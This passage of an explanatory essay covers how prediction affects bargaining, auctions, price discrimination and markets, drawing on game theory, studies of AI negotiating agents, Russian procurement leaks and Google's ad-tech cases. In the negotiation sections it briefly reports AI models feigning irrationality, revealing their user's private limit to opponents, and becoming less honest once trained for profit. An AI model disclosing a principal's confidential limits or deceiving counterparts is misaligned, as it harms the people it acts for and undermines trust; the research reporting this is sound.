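Whether better intelligence prevents attacks depends on whether having a bomb makes a state more or less likely to be attacked. Jelnov and colleagues assume that the enemy wants to destroy a bomb if there is one. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, consider a big power that may be willing to attack only if the small power has no bomb. The small power can then refuse inspections to keep the big power in doubt, and so get some of the protection of a bomb without the expense of building one.

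A simpler game shows how a predictor could remove this protection. Suppose the big power gains 4 by attacking an unarmed country and loses 10 by attacking an armed one. It attacks only if the chance that the country is armed is below 4/14, or about 29%. If 30% of small countries are armed and the big power can't tell which, it leaves them all alone. If a predictor identifies the armed ones, the other 70% lose their protection and have a strong reason to build weapons.

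Ambiguity can also do harm by hiding information from the big power, which may then make serious mistakes. Baliga and Sjöström find that it doesn't always save the small country from attack. A country may also need to seem weak to one rival and strong to another. Saddam apparently wanted Iran to believe that he had weapons, while the United States threatened to invade because it thought he did. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a country with two rivals, one that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if the country were becoming strong. Whether the country can stay ambiguous in equilibrium depends partly on how accurate its rivals' intelligence is.

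The economist Thomas Schelling described another use of uncertainty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and one side values a disputed island at 30. Nobody would believe its threat to start such a war over the island. But it might send warships, creating a 2% chance that the crisis escalates to nuclear war. Its expected loss from that risk is 20, which is less than the 30 it places on the island. If the rival values the island at only 10, it does better to back down than to accept the same risk.

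Predicting only that the risk was 2% wouldn't weaken this threat, because both sides already know that. But if a predictor could show whether this particular crisis would get out of control, the rival would learn in 98 cases out of 100 that it could safely stand firm. In the other two, both sides would know they had to stop. Crises would be safer, but the side that relied on the threat would have to defend the island in some other way.

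Leaders can also try to frighten a rival by seeming unpredictable or even irrational. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Gemini used this strategy on 29% of its turns, Claude on 14%, and GPT-5.2 never. The strategy works only while the rival can't tell that the irrationality is an act, and AI might become good at detecting the act. Schelling's threat is harder to see through when the danger comes from accidents, such as a collision between two warships or a false radar alarm, because no one decides on them in advance.

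## What happens to price bargaining when reservation prices can be inferred?

If AI could infer the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept, fewer good deals would fall through, but whoever had the information might take most of the gain. Buyers and sellers hide their limits for much the same reason that states exaggerate their resolve in a crisis, though when their bargaining fails, they lose a deal rather than go to war.

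### Why good deals fall through

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed a simple case in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). A seller's cost and a buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and each party knows only its own figure. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two prices.

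The buyer does better to offer less than her true value, because a lower offer saves her money whenever the sale still goes through. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12 and a seller with cost c asks for ⅔c + 1/4, so they trade only if v − c is at least 1/4. If the object is worth $60 to her and costs him $40, she offers about $48 and he asks for about $52, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $20.

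Half of all pairs could gain from a sale, but only 28% of all pairs make one. Even so, they realize 84% of the possible gain, because the sales they miss are the least valuable ones. The gap d between value and cost has density 1 − d for d between 0 and 1, so the average possible gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Sales happen only when d is at least 1/4, so the average realized gain is the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64.

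Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other way of bargaining achieves more on average in this example. They also proved that some loss is unavoidable under broad conditions, because no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the parties trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. The theorem assumes that value and cost are independent, that each party knows only its own, and that each figure could fall anywhere in a continuous range. The two ranges overlap, so a sale isn't always worthwhile. The theorem also assumes that both parties care only about their average gain, that either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and that no outsider subsidizes them.

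To see why, suppose a procedure did produce every worthwhile sale in the example. A buyer with value v would then trade with probability v, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. She could act like a buyer with a slightly lower value and pay what that buyer pays. To remove this temptation, the procedure must make her expected gain rise with v at a rate equal to her chance of trading, so she must gain at least v²/2. That averages 1/6 across buyers, and sellers must gain an average of 1/6 for the same reason. Together they need 1/3, but the sales create only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to pay the rest. This required gain is called an information rent, and each side gets it only because the other side doesn't know its limit.

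The theorem requires doubt about whether a sale is worthwhile, as Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*. If everyone knows that the cost is below $40 and the value above $60, a fixed price of $50 always works. The theorem also relies on the continuous ranges of costs and values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case where the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value is either 0 or 3. The only worthwhile sale is between a seller with a cost of 1 and a buyer with a value of 3, and a fixed price of 2 always produces it.

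### Who gets the recovered gains

A seller who can infer the buyer's value knows whether a sale is worthwhile and what price the buyer would accept, so no worthwhile sale has to fail. How they split the gain depends on who has the information and who sets the price. The table shows average gains when the buyer's value and the seller's cost each range from $0 to $100. A final offer is one the other side can only accept or reject.

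| Who knows the other's limit | How they set the price | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Both name a price and trade at the midpoint | 7.03 | 7.03 | 14.06 |
| Neither | Seller makes a final offer | 8.33 | 4.17 | 12.50 |
| Seller only | Seller makes a final offer | 16.67 | 0 | 16.67 |
| Buyer only | Buyer makes a final offer | 0 | 16.67 | 16.67 |
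| Both | They split the gain equally | 8.33 | 8.33 | 16.67 |

Suppose a seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer whose value for the item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If he doesn't know her value, his best price is halfway between his cost and $100, which loses the sale whenever her value is above his cost but below his price. If he can infer her value, he asks for just under it whenever it exceeds his cost, and he captures nearly all the gains from trade. On average, half of his extra profit comes from sales that would otherwise have been lost, and the other half is surplus the buyer would have kept.

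The seller benefits from knowing the buyer's value only if he also makes the final offer. If the buyer makes it without knowing his cost, he can only accept or reject her price.

### Why a buyer might stop investing

A buyer who expects to lose her information rent may act differently before the bargaining starts. Suppose a supplier's component is worth 100 to a factory owner. She could spend 20 to adapt her machines and raise its value to 130, for a net gain of 10. But if the supplier can infer the new value and make a final offer, it will charge 130, and she will lose the 20 she spent. She foresees this and leaves the machines as they are.

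Even if they split every gain equally, she would get only 15 of the extra 30 and lose 5. She adapts her machines only if she expects to keep more than two thirds of the increase.

The supplier's ignorance can protect her. If it sells to many customers and can't tell which of them value the component most, it charges them all the same price, so she keeps the whole 30. If all the customers made the same investment, the price would rise, but usually by less than 30. For example, a supplier with no production costs would charge 50 if its customers' values were spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 65 if those values all rose by 30.

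The supplier also loses from being able to see her value. If it could commit beforehand to a price of 105, she would adapt her machines and gain 5, and it would earn 105 instead of 100. Without that commitment, she expects it to raise the price to 130 once she has spent the money, so she doesn't adapt them.

### Ten AI models with three levels of information

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten AI models trade when they know more about each other's limits. In most tests, copies of the same model played every role, each instructed to maximize its own gain. At the lowest level of information, each agent knew only its own values or costs. The higher levels added the following.

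| Setting | Rules | Partial information adds | Full information adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resource trade | Two agents swap units of two goods, with up to eight messages | Which good the other prefers | How much the other values each good |
| Bargaining | A buyer and a seller alternate offers over one object, with two, four or six messages | Whether any price would benefit both | The exact value and cost |
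| Double auction | Three buyers and three sellers each name one price, all at once | The order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs | All the exact values and costs |

Full information helped some models in resource trade and harmed others, but in the auctions it lowered total gains for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of the results follow, as percentages of the largest possible total gain.

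| Setting | Model | Partial information | Full information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resource trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Resource trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Resource trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Resource trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Double auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Double auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Double auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
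| Double auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Double auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. For every model, these pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains, but they often failed to trade because the seller asked for more than the buyer had bid. If a seller with a cost of 40 sees that the buyer's value is 80, he may ask for 70, while she sees his cost and bids 50. The damage was greatest where every worthwhile pair had a lot to gain, since each side could then try to capture more.

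In resource trade, knowing exact values made it easier to find good swaps but also easier to demand lopsided ones. Two Claude Sonnet 5 agents with partial information swapped two units for two and achieved the whole possible gain. With full information in the same market, one agent got two units for one, which raised its own gain but cut the total to 75% of the maximum. Good swaps were harder to find with ten goods instead of two, and full information then raised total gains for nine of the ten models. Full information had hurt GPT-5.1 with two goods, but with ten it improved the model's result from 63.8% to 80.4%.

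### Equilibrium play or model quirks?

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem can't explain the failed auctions, because with full information nobody has a hidden limit. But the agents still don't know what the others will demand, and in game theory that uncertainty can prevent a trade. Suppose the seller with a cost of 40 and the buyer with a value of 80 must each name either 50 or 70. If the seller asks for 50 and the buyer bids 70, they trade at 60 and gain 20 each. If they name the same price, one gains 30 and the other 10. If the seller asks for 70 and the buyer bids 50, they don't trade.

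In one equilibrium of this game, each side makes the tougher demand half the time, so they fail to trade a quarter of the time and realize 75% of the possible gain. In other equilibria, both name the same price and always trade. Losses like those of Claude Opus 5.5 are therefore possible in equilibrium but not inevitable.

Bargaining is a clearer test because theory makes a definite prediction. Under the rules, whoever spoke first also made the last offer, so with full information that agent could hold out and take almost all the gain from trade. With two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the gain when they spoke first and 0.4% when they spoke second, which is very close to the prediction. With partial information, the figures were 68.8% and 27.4%. With six messages and full information, Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7% when they spoke first, but several other models departed from the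 prediction by dividing the gain much more evenly.

Some models also closed more deals but on worse terms for one side, as theory would suggest. With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93.3%. But the average fairness of its agreements, on a scale where an equal split scores 1, fell from 0.84 (the score of a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (about the score of a 94–6 split).

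Other behaviour was plainly mistaken. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making prices in 13 of 180 bargaining sessions without full information, and in 11 of those cases it had written in its reasoning that it should reject the offer. Erdogan and colleagues ran all the models at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have changed the results. But the auction losses also occurred when different models played each other, with all six pairings of four models doing 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points worse with full information.

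Some mistakes increase the total gains from trade. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies traders in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game who don't fully work out the equilibrium. Traders who assume that the other side names prices at random demand too much, and together they realize less than equilibrium traders would. Those who expect the other side to bargain this aggressively demand too little, and together they realize more. This second mistake might partly explain the models' near-perfect auctions with partial information. If so, better reasoning could lower the total gains.

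### Can AI agents find a hidden limit and use it?

Offers can reveal a buyer's limit even if nobody states it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. Her second increase is 40% of her first. If that pattern continued, her offers would level off at about $3,017, and her actual budget is $3,000. Rani trained three standard machine-learning models on simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Their estimates were within $300 of the budget about 82–83% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the middle of that range. Adding random noise to the offers roughly halved the models' accuracy. However, the simulated buyers followed a formula that ended exactly at their budget, and real buyers' budgets may be harder to infer.

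Language models' offers can also reveal private information. In supply-chain bargaining, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the quantities buyers first proposed revealed their type. Models also often state their limits outright. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models negotiate for a user, and they disclosed the user's limit in 2–80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu also tested a simple rule-based negotiator against an opponent programmed to exploit any disclosure. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced the negotiator's gains from 70% of the achievable amount to zero.

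Language models have been worse at inferring limits. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against programmed opponents whose limit, urgency and attitude were hidden. Over ten rounds of offers, no leading model's estimates of these traits became more accurate overall, and some became less accurate. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, still captured 69% of the available gain, so a model can bargain well without inferring its opponent's traits well.

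Zhang and colleagues then told the models their opponents' actual traits. This information was enough for Claude Opus 4.7 to beat the reference strategy the researchers had calculated, but it barely helped the much older GPT-4o-mini.

But the same Claude Opus 4.7 did badly with such knowledge against another AI agent. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. When only one side knew both limits, that side got 28–42% of the possible gain, although in theory it should get more than half. The uninformed side, not knowing how little the other could concede, opened with an ambitious price, and the informed side moved towards it. Claude Opus 4.7 got 28% as an informed seller and 35% as an informed buyer.

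Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar when models negotiated ten terms of a car sale. The agents correctly identified the other side's priorities in their reasoning, but telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. The seller mostly used the information to accommodate the buyer. But the paper also cites a 2024 study by Deng and others in which models did exploit an information advantage over price.

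The rules of the negotiation probably explain part of the disagreement. In Erdogan and colleagues' two-message games, sellers played by all ten models gained when they alone had exact information and made the only offer. When the buyer made the only offer, the same information did not help the sellers played by nine of the models, as expected. An agent that can make a final offer has little chance of being persuaded to give up its advantage.

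Training can also remove this weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. As an informed buyer, it moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain, and it became less honest. When they trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of the maximum. So the generosity of today's informed agents is a poor guide to how negotiators will behave once companies train them for profit.

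A seller can also profit from differences between buyers without first identifying any buyer's limit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five leading models with private limits. The most successful model opened far above its cost, then came down gradually, so buyers who valued the item highly could pay more than others. It won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals.

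### How far information can shift the gains

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices according to how much they are willing to pay. It can leave customers better or worse off, depending on what the seller knows.

Suppose a seller with no production costs has 18 customers. Six would pay up to $10, six up to $20 and six up to $30. If he can't tell them apart, his best single price is $20, which earns him $240. The six customers with the lowest limit buy nothing. If he can infer every limit, he can charge each customer that amount, so everybody buys, but he takes the whole gain of $360.

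Now suppose a platform that knows the limits tells him only which of three groups each customer is in.

| Group | Customers with a limit of $10 | Limit of $20 | Limit of $30 | Prices that earn the most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6 | 2 | 4 | $10, $20 or $30, each earning $120 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | $20 or $30, each earning $60 |
| Third | 0 | 3 | 0 | $20, earning $60 |

If, in each group, he picks the lowest of the best prices, everybody buys. He earns the same $240 as before, and the customers' gain rises from $60 to $120. If he picks the highest, he still earns $240, but the customers gain nothing. In a larger market, slight changes to the groups would give him a reason to prefer one price over the other.

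| What the seller knows | Seller's gain | Customers' gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about individuals | $240 | $60 | $300 |
| Every customer's limit | $360 | $0 | $360 |
| The three groups, with the lowest best prices | $240 | $120 | $360 |
| The three groups, with the highest best prices | $240 | $0 | $240 |

Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris showed in *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (2015) how wide this range is. The seller can't earn less than he would without the information, since he can ignore it. Customers can't lose, because they can refuse to buy. The seller's and customers' combined gain can't exceed the gain from making every worthwhile sale. Any division within these limits is possible with some way of grouping the customers.

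Customers do best here when the seller knows something about them but not too much. If the seller has a more accurate predictor, the outcome moves towards the second row, where he takes everything. A platform with an equally accurate predictor could produce the third row, if it wanted to help customers and the seller had no better source of information about them.

Hiding each person's data wouldn't necessarily change this. *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (Kuwahara and Mikami, 2026) proved that a platform can still produce the same range of outcomes when its public announcement reveals nothing about any single buyer. Suppose two buyers each have a limit of $10 or $20, with equal chances, and the platform announces only whether their limits match. The announcement alone reveals neither limit. But if one buyer tells the seller her limit, the seller can work out the other buyer's.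 She has no reason to lie, because her answer affects only the other buyer's price.

A customer can also pay more because of data about people who resemble her. Suppose a policy is worth either $300 or $100 to each customer and costs the insurer nothing to provide. The insurer charges a customer $300 if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that she values the policy at $300, and $100 otherwise. If data about similar customers raises its estimate from 30% to 36%, her price rises from $100 to $300 although she disclosed nothing. The opposite change in the estimate would lower her price to $100. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, finds more generally that such data can hurt customers who had a low price and help those who had a high one. Under perfect competition the effect disappears, because rival insurers would undercut any price above cost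 even if they knew how much she would pay.

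## Do sealed-bid auctions still work when rivals' bids can be predicted?

Sealed-bid auctions can work well when every bidder knows what the others would pay, but a single bidder who can foresee the others' bids profits at their expense and the seller's. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. Bidding the object's full value to her would leave her no gain from winning, so each bidder offers less, by an amount that depends on what she expects her rivals to bid. Governments often hire contractors in the same way, except that the lowest bid wins.

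### One bidder who foresees the other's bid

Suppose Ann and Bob bid for a painting. Its value to each of them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each knows only their own value. If Bob always bids half his value, his bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, so a bid of b by Ann wins with probability 2b. If the painting is worth v to her, her average gain is

(v − b) × 2b,

which is largest when b = v/2. Bidding half is therefore the best reply to a rival who bids half, and both doing so is an equilibrium. The painting always goes to the person who values it more. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the seller earns an average of 1/3.

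Now suppose Bob can foresee Ann's bid. If the painting is worth more to him than her bid, he matches it and wins, assuming ties go to him. Otherwise Ann wins. Her bid of b now wins only if Bob's value is below b, which has probability b. Her average gain is (v − b) × b, which is still largest when she bids v/2. Her best bid is unchanged because her chance of winning has halved for every bid she might make.

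Whoever wins now pays Ann's bid, which averages 1/4, so the seller loses a quarter of the revenue. Bob also wins some auctions even though Ann values the item more. If Ann's value is v, this happens whenever his value is between v/2 and v, which has probability v/2, or 1/4 on average.

If both values are public instead, the person with the lower value bids that amount and the other bids just above it. The loser gains nothing by bidding so high, but if she bid less, the winner would lower his bid too, and she could then outbid him. The price is therefore the lower of the two values, so the seller still earns 1/3 on average, as when nobody could predict anything. The painting again goes to the person who values it more.

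Bob might also know Ann's value but be unable to predict her bid. If she always bid half her value, he could work out the bid, so she does better to choose at random from a range of bids that starts at half her value. He then knows only how likely each bid is, and he often bids more than he needed to win.

| What the bidders know | Ann's average gain | Bob's average gain | Seller's average revenue | Total |
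| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only their own values | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Bob foresees Ann's bid | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Bob knows Ann's value but not her bid | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Both know both values | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In this example, the losses come from one-sided prediction. Ann loses the same amount whether Bob knows her value or her bid, but the seller loses only if Bob knows her bid.

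Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2017), in *Auctions and Leaks*, studied auctions in which one bidder sometimes sees the other's bid before bidding. If this happens with probability p, and values are scaled from 0 to 1, the theory predicts revenue of 1/3 − p/12. They tested the theory on 96 students, whose values ranged from 20 to 120. Students whose bids might leak bid about the same however likely a leak was, as the theory predicts. Those who saw a bid they could profitably beat did so 97% of the time, although some paid far more than they had to. A certain leak reduced revenue by about 12.5 points, compared with the predicted 8.3.

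### Where the lesson fails

Ann's bid stays the same only for certain distributions of values, such as the even one above. *The effect of corruption on bidding behavior in first-price auctions* (Arozamena and Weinschelbaum, 2009) shows that for other distributions, an honest bidder may bid either more or less when a rival can see her bid. Suppose low values are more common than high ones, with the probability density falling linearly from 2 at a value of 0 to 0 at a value of 1. A bidder with a value of 1 would bid 0.33 in an ordinary auction but about 0.42 if she knew her rival would see her bid. Even so, the seller's average revenue falls from 0.20 to about 0.15.

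The lesson also fails when bidders are unsure what the object is worth to them. In *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017) fixed the distribution of values and asked how low the winning bids could go, considering all the information bidders might have about those values. In a short introduction to the paper, Bergemann and colleagues give an example that would fit an auction of drilling rights. The rights are worth the same to both bidders, and that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

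| What the bidders know about the shared value | How they bid | Seller's average revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both know nothing, or both know it exactly | Both bid what they expect it to be | 1/2 |
| Only Bob knows it | Bob bids half of it, and Ann picks a bid at random between 0 and 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Each has a private estimate, and the higher estimate is correct | Each bids a third of their own estimate | 1/6 |

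In this case, the seller loses more when both bidders have partial information than when one of them knows everything. Revenue can't fall below 1/6, because if winning bids were any lower, a bidder could gain by raising all her low bids.

With the independent values from the painting example, their formula gives a minimum revenue of about 0.10, well below the 1/4 that the seller earned when Bob could foresee Ann's bid. Revenue falls this low only if the bidders are unsure of their own values. It can rise as high as 2/3, the whole possible gain, if the bidders know roughly how high the highest value is but not who has it. In the most wasteful case, each bidder learns only the other's value, and the painting always goes to the person who values it less.

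A seller can also do badly when bidders know their own values. *Extremal Information Structures in the First Price Auction* examines two bidders who each have one of two possible values. Revenue is lowest when each bidder gets a noisy signal of the other's value and the two signals are correlated. So giving every bidder the same kind of AI forecast wouldn't necessarily protect the seller. The forecasts might also have to be accurate or public.

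### Leaked bids in Russian procurement

The best field evidence on one-sided foresight comes from corruption. Russian public bodies award small contracts, such as repairing a roof or delivering food to a school, through sealed bids. A corrupt official can open the bids early and tell a favoured firm the bid it has to beat.

Andreyanov, Davidson and Korovkin (2019), in *Detecting Auctioneer Corruption*, searched for such leaks in 4.3 million auctions from 2011 to 2016. A firm that wants to see every rival's bid has to bid last, so leaks should make the last bidder win unusually often. Korovkin (2018), in *Essays on Firms and Institutions*, reports that in auctions with three bidders, the last bidder won 39.7% of the time and each of the others won 30.1%. If the last bidder wins every leaked auction and a third of the rest, the difference between these figures, 9.6%, is the share of auctions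 that were leaked. Korovkin estimates that share at 10.8% for all the auctions in the analysis. Scaled up to the whole period, this implies leaks in more than 380,000 auctions, for contracts worth $1.2 billion.

The method assumes that honest firms' prices are unrelated to when they bid. Ivanov and Nesterov (2019), in *Stealed-bid Auctions*, point out that this assumption can fail because of the leaks. An honest firm that fears a leak has reason to bid late. A firm with low costs has the most to lose from a leak, so it may bid later and lower than others. Late bids would then win more often even in honest auctions.

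To correct for this, Ivanov and Nesterov created placebo auctions by deleting the winner from each real one. The runner-up became the winner, and the third-placed firm became the runner-up. Any link between lateness and success that remained probably reflected honest behaviour, because a firm that had seen the other bids would normally have won. They trained a neural network to tell winners from runners-up using four main clues:

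- whether the firm bid last
- how close to the deadline it bid
- how narrowly it beat the next bid
- whether it had dealt with the same official before

The network was right 53.8% of the time on real auctions and 50.9% of the time on placebo ones. The estimated share of auctions with leaks, based on patterns in the network's predictions, was about 9% for real auctions and only 0.2% for placebo ones.

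Leaks were associated with prices that were higher by about 10.5% of the maximum the public body would pay. This is close to what simple theory implies. In a procurement version of the painting example, with two firms whose costs are spread evenly between zero and the maximum price, a leak raises the average price by a twelfth of the maximum, or 8.3%. The match may be partly luck, since most of the auctions behind the estimate had more than two bidders. Because most auctions had no leak, the extra cost across all of them was about 1.5% of the total price.

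Korovkin also found that honest firms bid lower when the official was more corrupt, apparently to make themselves harder to undercut, and this offset part of the damage. If the relationship is causal, ending the leaks would cut prices by about 3%. But among the officials and firms that took part most often, prices were lowest with some corruption rather than none, because a small risk of leaks made honest firms compete harder.

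Neither team had proven leaks to check its method against. Some cartels could produce a similar pattern by having their chosen winner bid last, although the winner wouldn't need to wait until the final minutes or know the official. These methods also can't detect leaks in auctions with only one bidder, which made up about half of Ivanov and Nesterov's data.

The official has a strong incentive to leak bids. In the painting example, Bob gains an average of 1/8 from seeing Ann's bid, while the seller loses 1/12. Bob could therefore afford a bribe larger than the official's loss, even if the official received all the revenue. Knyazev and Pivard (2026), in *Contracts to Prevent Corruption in Auctions*, find that sellers can often remove this incentive by tying officials' pay to revenue, even where anti-corruption institutions are weak. In this example, however, pay would have to rise faster than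 revenue over at least some range. Changing officials' pay would not stop a firm that could predict the bids without their help.

### Online advertising

When someone opens a web page, advertisers may bid for the space on it in an auction that lasts a fraction of a second. Google has run both DFP, the software that publishers use to sell the space, and AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for it. The European Commission concluded in September 2025 that Google had used DFP to favour AdX. According to the Commission's press release, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced, DFP gave AdX the value of the best rival bid in advance, which AdX had to beat to win. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU fines Google €2.95 billion for ad breaches* reports that the Commission ordered Google to end such practices.

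An American court also ruled against Google, partly over its "Last Look" policy. The court found that such policies helped Google overcharge publishers and control how they priced their space, according to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026). The government asked the court to make Google sell AdX and DFP, but in September 2026 the judge ordered Google only to change its behaviour. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief" and said Google would have to integrate its products closely with rivals' products.

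AdX didn't have to predict the price it had to beat, because DFP supplied it. Advertisers' software does use past auctions to forecast how much it will take to win, and then lowers its bids to match, a practice called bid shading. When everyone does this, it may just bring bidders closer to the equilibrium, which already assumes that they know how likely each rival bid is. A forecast would have to reveal much more than these odds to have the same effect as a leak. An AI might manage that if a rival's software always made the same bid in the same situation, but the rival could respond by making its bids partly random.

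### Why a market can close when one side knows too much

Buyers and sellers on a stock exchange also make offers without knowing what others know, and many of them trade because they think they know more. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $80 or $120. Bob has seen the company's accounts, and he offers to sell Ann a share for $100. He would make this offer only if the accounts showed it was worth $80, so she should refuse. She should refuse any price above $80 for the same reason, and at $80 he gains nothing by selling.

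Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this, the no-trade theorem, in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). If traders start with the same beliefs, have already made every trade they want for other reasons, and are commonly known to be rational, new private information gives them no reason to trade with each other. Each trader would infer from the other's willingness to accept a price that the price is a bad one to agree to.

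Real markets stay open partly because people also trade for reasons unrelated to information, such as selling shares to buy a house or buying them to save for retirement. Dealers lose money to traders who know more than they do, and recover it by charging everyone a margin.

Suppose 60% of a dealer's customers use a private AI forecast of whether the share is worth $80 or $120, and buy or sell accordingly. The rest are equally likely to want to buy or sell for reasons of their own, and will accept a price up to $10 worse than the average value of $100. If the forecast is right with probability a, a share that someone wants to buy from the dealer is worth an average of

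100 + 20 × 0.6 × (2a − 1) dollars.

To break even, the dealer has to charge at least this much when selling shares and pay less than $100 by the same margin when buying them.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Dealer's selling price | Dealer's buying price | Do the other customers trade? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (a coin toss) | $100.00 | $100.00 | Yes |
| 70% | $104.80 | $95.20 | Yes |
| 90% | $109.60 | $90.40 | Yes |
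| 95% | $110.80 | $89.20 | No |

Once the forecast is more than about 92% accurate, the other customers leave. Only those with the forecast remain, and the dealer can't profit from them at any price they would accept, so the market closes. This is adverse selection again, as in insurance. Here it happens because the informed traders' forecasts improve, even though the number of informed traders does not increase.

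If the forecast were public, the dealer would adjust the price to match it, so nobody would have an advantage and the other customers could trade without paying a margin. But once the forecast was published, it would be too late to insure against any bad news in it, as with public forecasts of illness.

### Who pays for research if prices reveal it?

If people can learn everything from a market price, nobody has a reason to pay for the research behind it. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described this paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose it costs $5 per share to find out whether a share is worth $80 or $120. If nobody does the research, the price stays at $100, and someone who paid for the research could gain $20 per share. If the price always revealed the answer, those who paid would lose their $5, so they would stop paying, and the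 price would no longer reveal anything.

Research can still cover its cost if prices reveal only part of what researchers know. Other people's trades hide the rest, because outsiders can't tell whether a price rose on good news or because somebody had cash to invest. If trading by researchers moves the price three quarters of the way from $100 to the true value, the remaining profit is $5, which just covers the cost of the research. If AI cut that cost to $1, people would keep doing research until the price had moved 95% of the way. In this simple version, cheaper prediction makes prices more informative.

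### Better forecasts can leave less news in prices

That conclusion can fail if AI makes people rely less on what they discover for themselves. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models investors who can all read the same public records and who each have a private clue, such as a supplier's remark that orders are strong. A better AI extracts more from the public records, so the clue changes its forecast less. The investor then trades less on the clue, so less of that information is reflected in the price.

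A better forecast also lowers the investor's risk, which encourages larger trades, so the net effect isn't obvious. In a simple version of Shimao's model, an investor trades on a clue in proportion to β/v, where β is how much the clue moves the forecast and v is the uncertainty that remains. Suppose a clue about a company's sales has an error variance of 4, and other, unpredictable events add 4 to the variance of the share's value. If public analysis leaves a variance of 4 in the effect of sales, β is 0.5, v is 6 and the ratio is 0.083. If better AI cuts that variance to 1, β falls to 0.2 and v to 4.8, so the ratio halves to 0.042. Without the other events, the two changes would cancel out, and the investor would trade on the clue as much as before.

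In one of Shimao's calculated markets, a measure of how precisely the price reveals private news falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when some investors adopt the better AI, then to 2.07 once all investors have retrained their models on the new prices. In one example, much of this further loss comes from investors who never bought the better AI.

At the same time, prices can become more useful to some people because they also carry conclusions the AI drew from public records. In another calculated market, as the AI spreads, the information a less capable observer gets from the price rises by about 36%, while the information the price adds beyond the best public analysis falls by about 13%. Shimao found the same pattern in markets of neural networks that learned to trade. The networks' benefit from upgrading to a more powerful model also fell by 44% as their competitors upgraded, because prices already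 revealed some of what they would have learned by upgrading, so an arms race in trading AI might slow down by itself.

Evidence from outside these simulated markets is suggestive but indirect. Shimao used 58,807 quarterly results from American companies to test how much current market data, such as share prices, improved earnings forecasts. Adding the market data reduced the error of a simple statistical model by 0.60% and that of a richer one by only 0.14%. In another test, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol received the same company data and a made-up private estimate of earnings. When the data included past market returns, the newer model changed its forecast about 6% less in response to the private estimate. This shows that better forecasters can rely less on private information, but it doesn't show that real share prices have become less informative.

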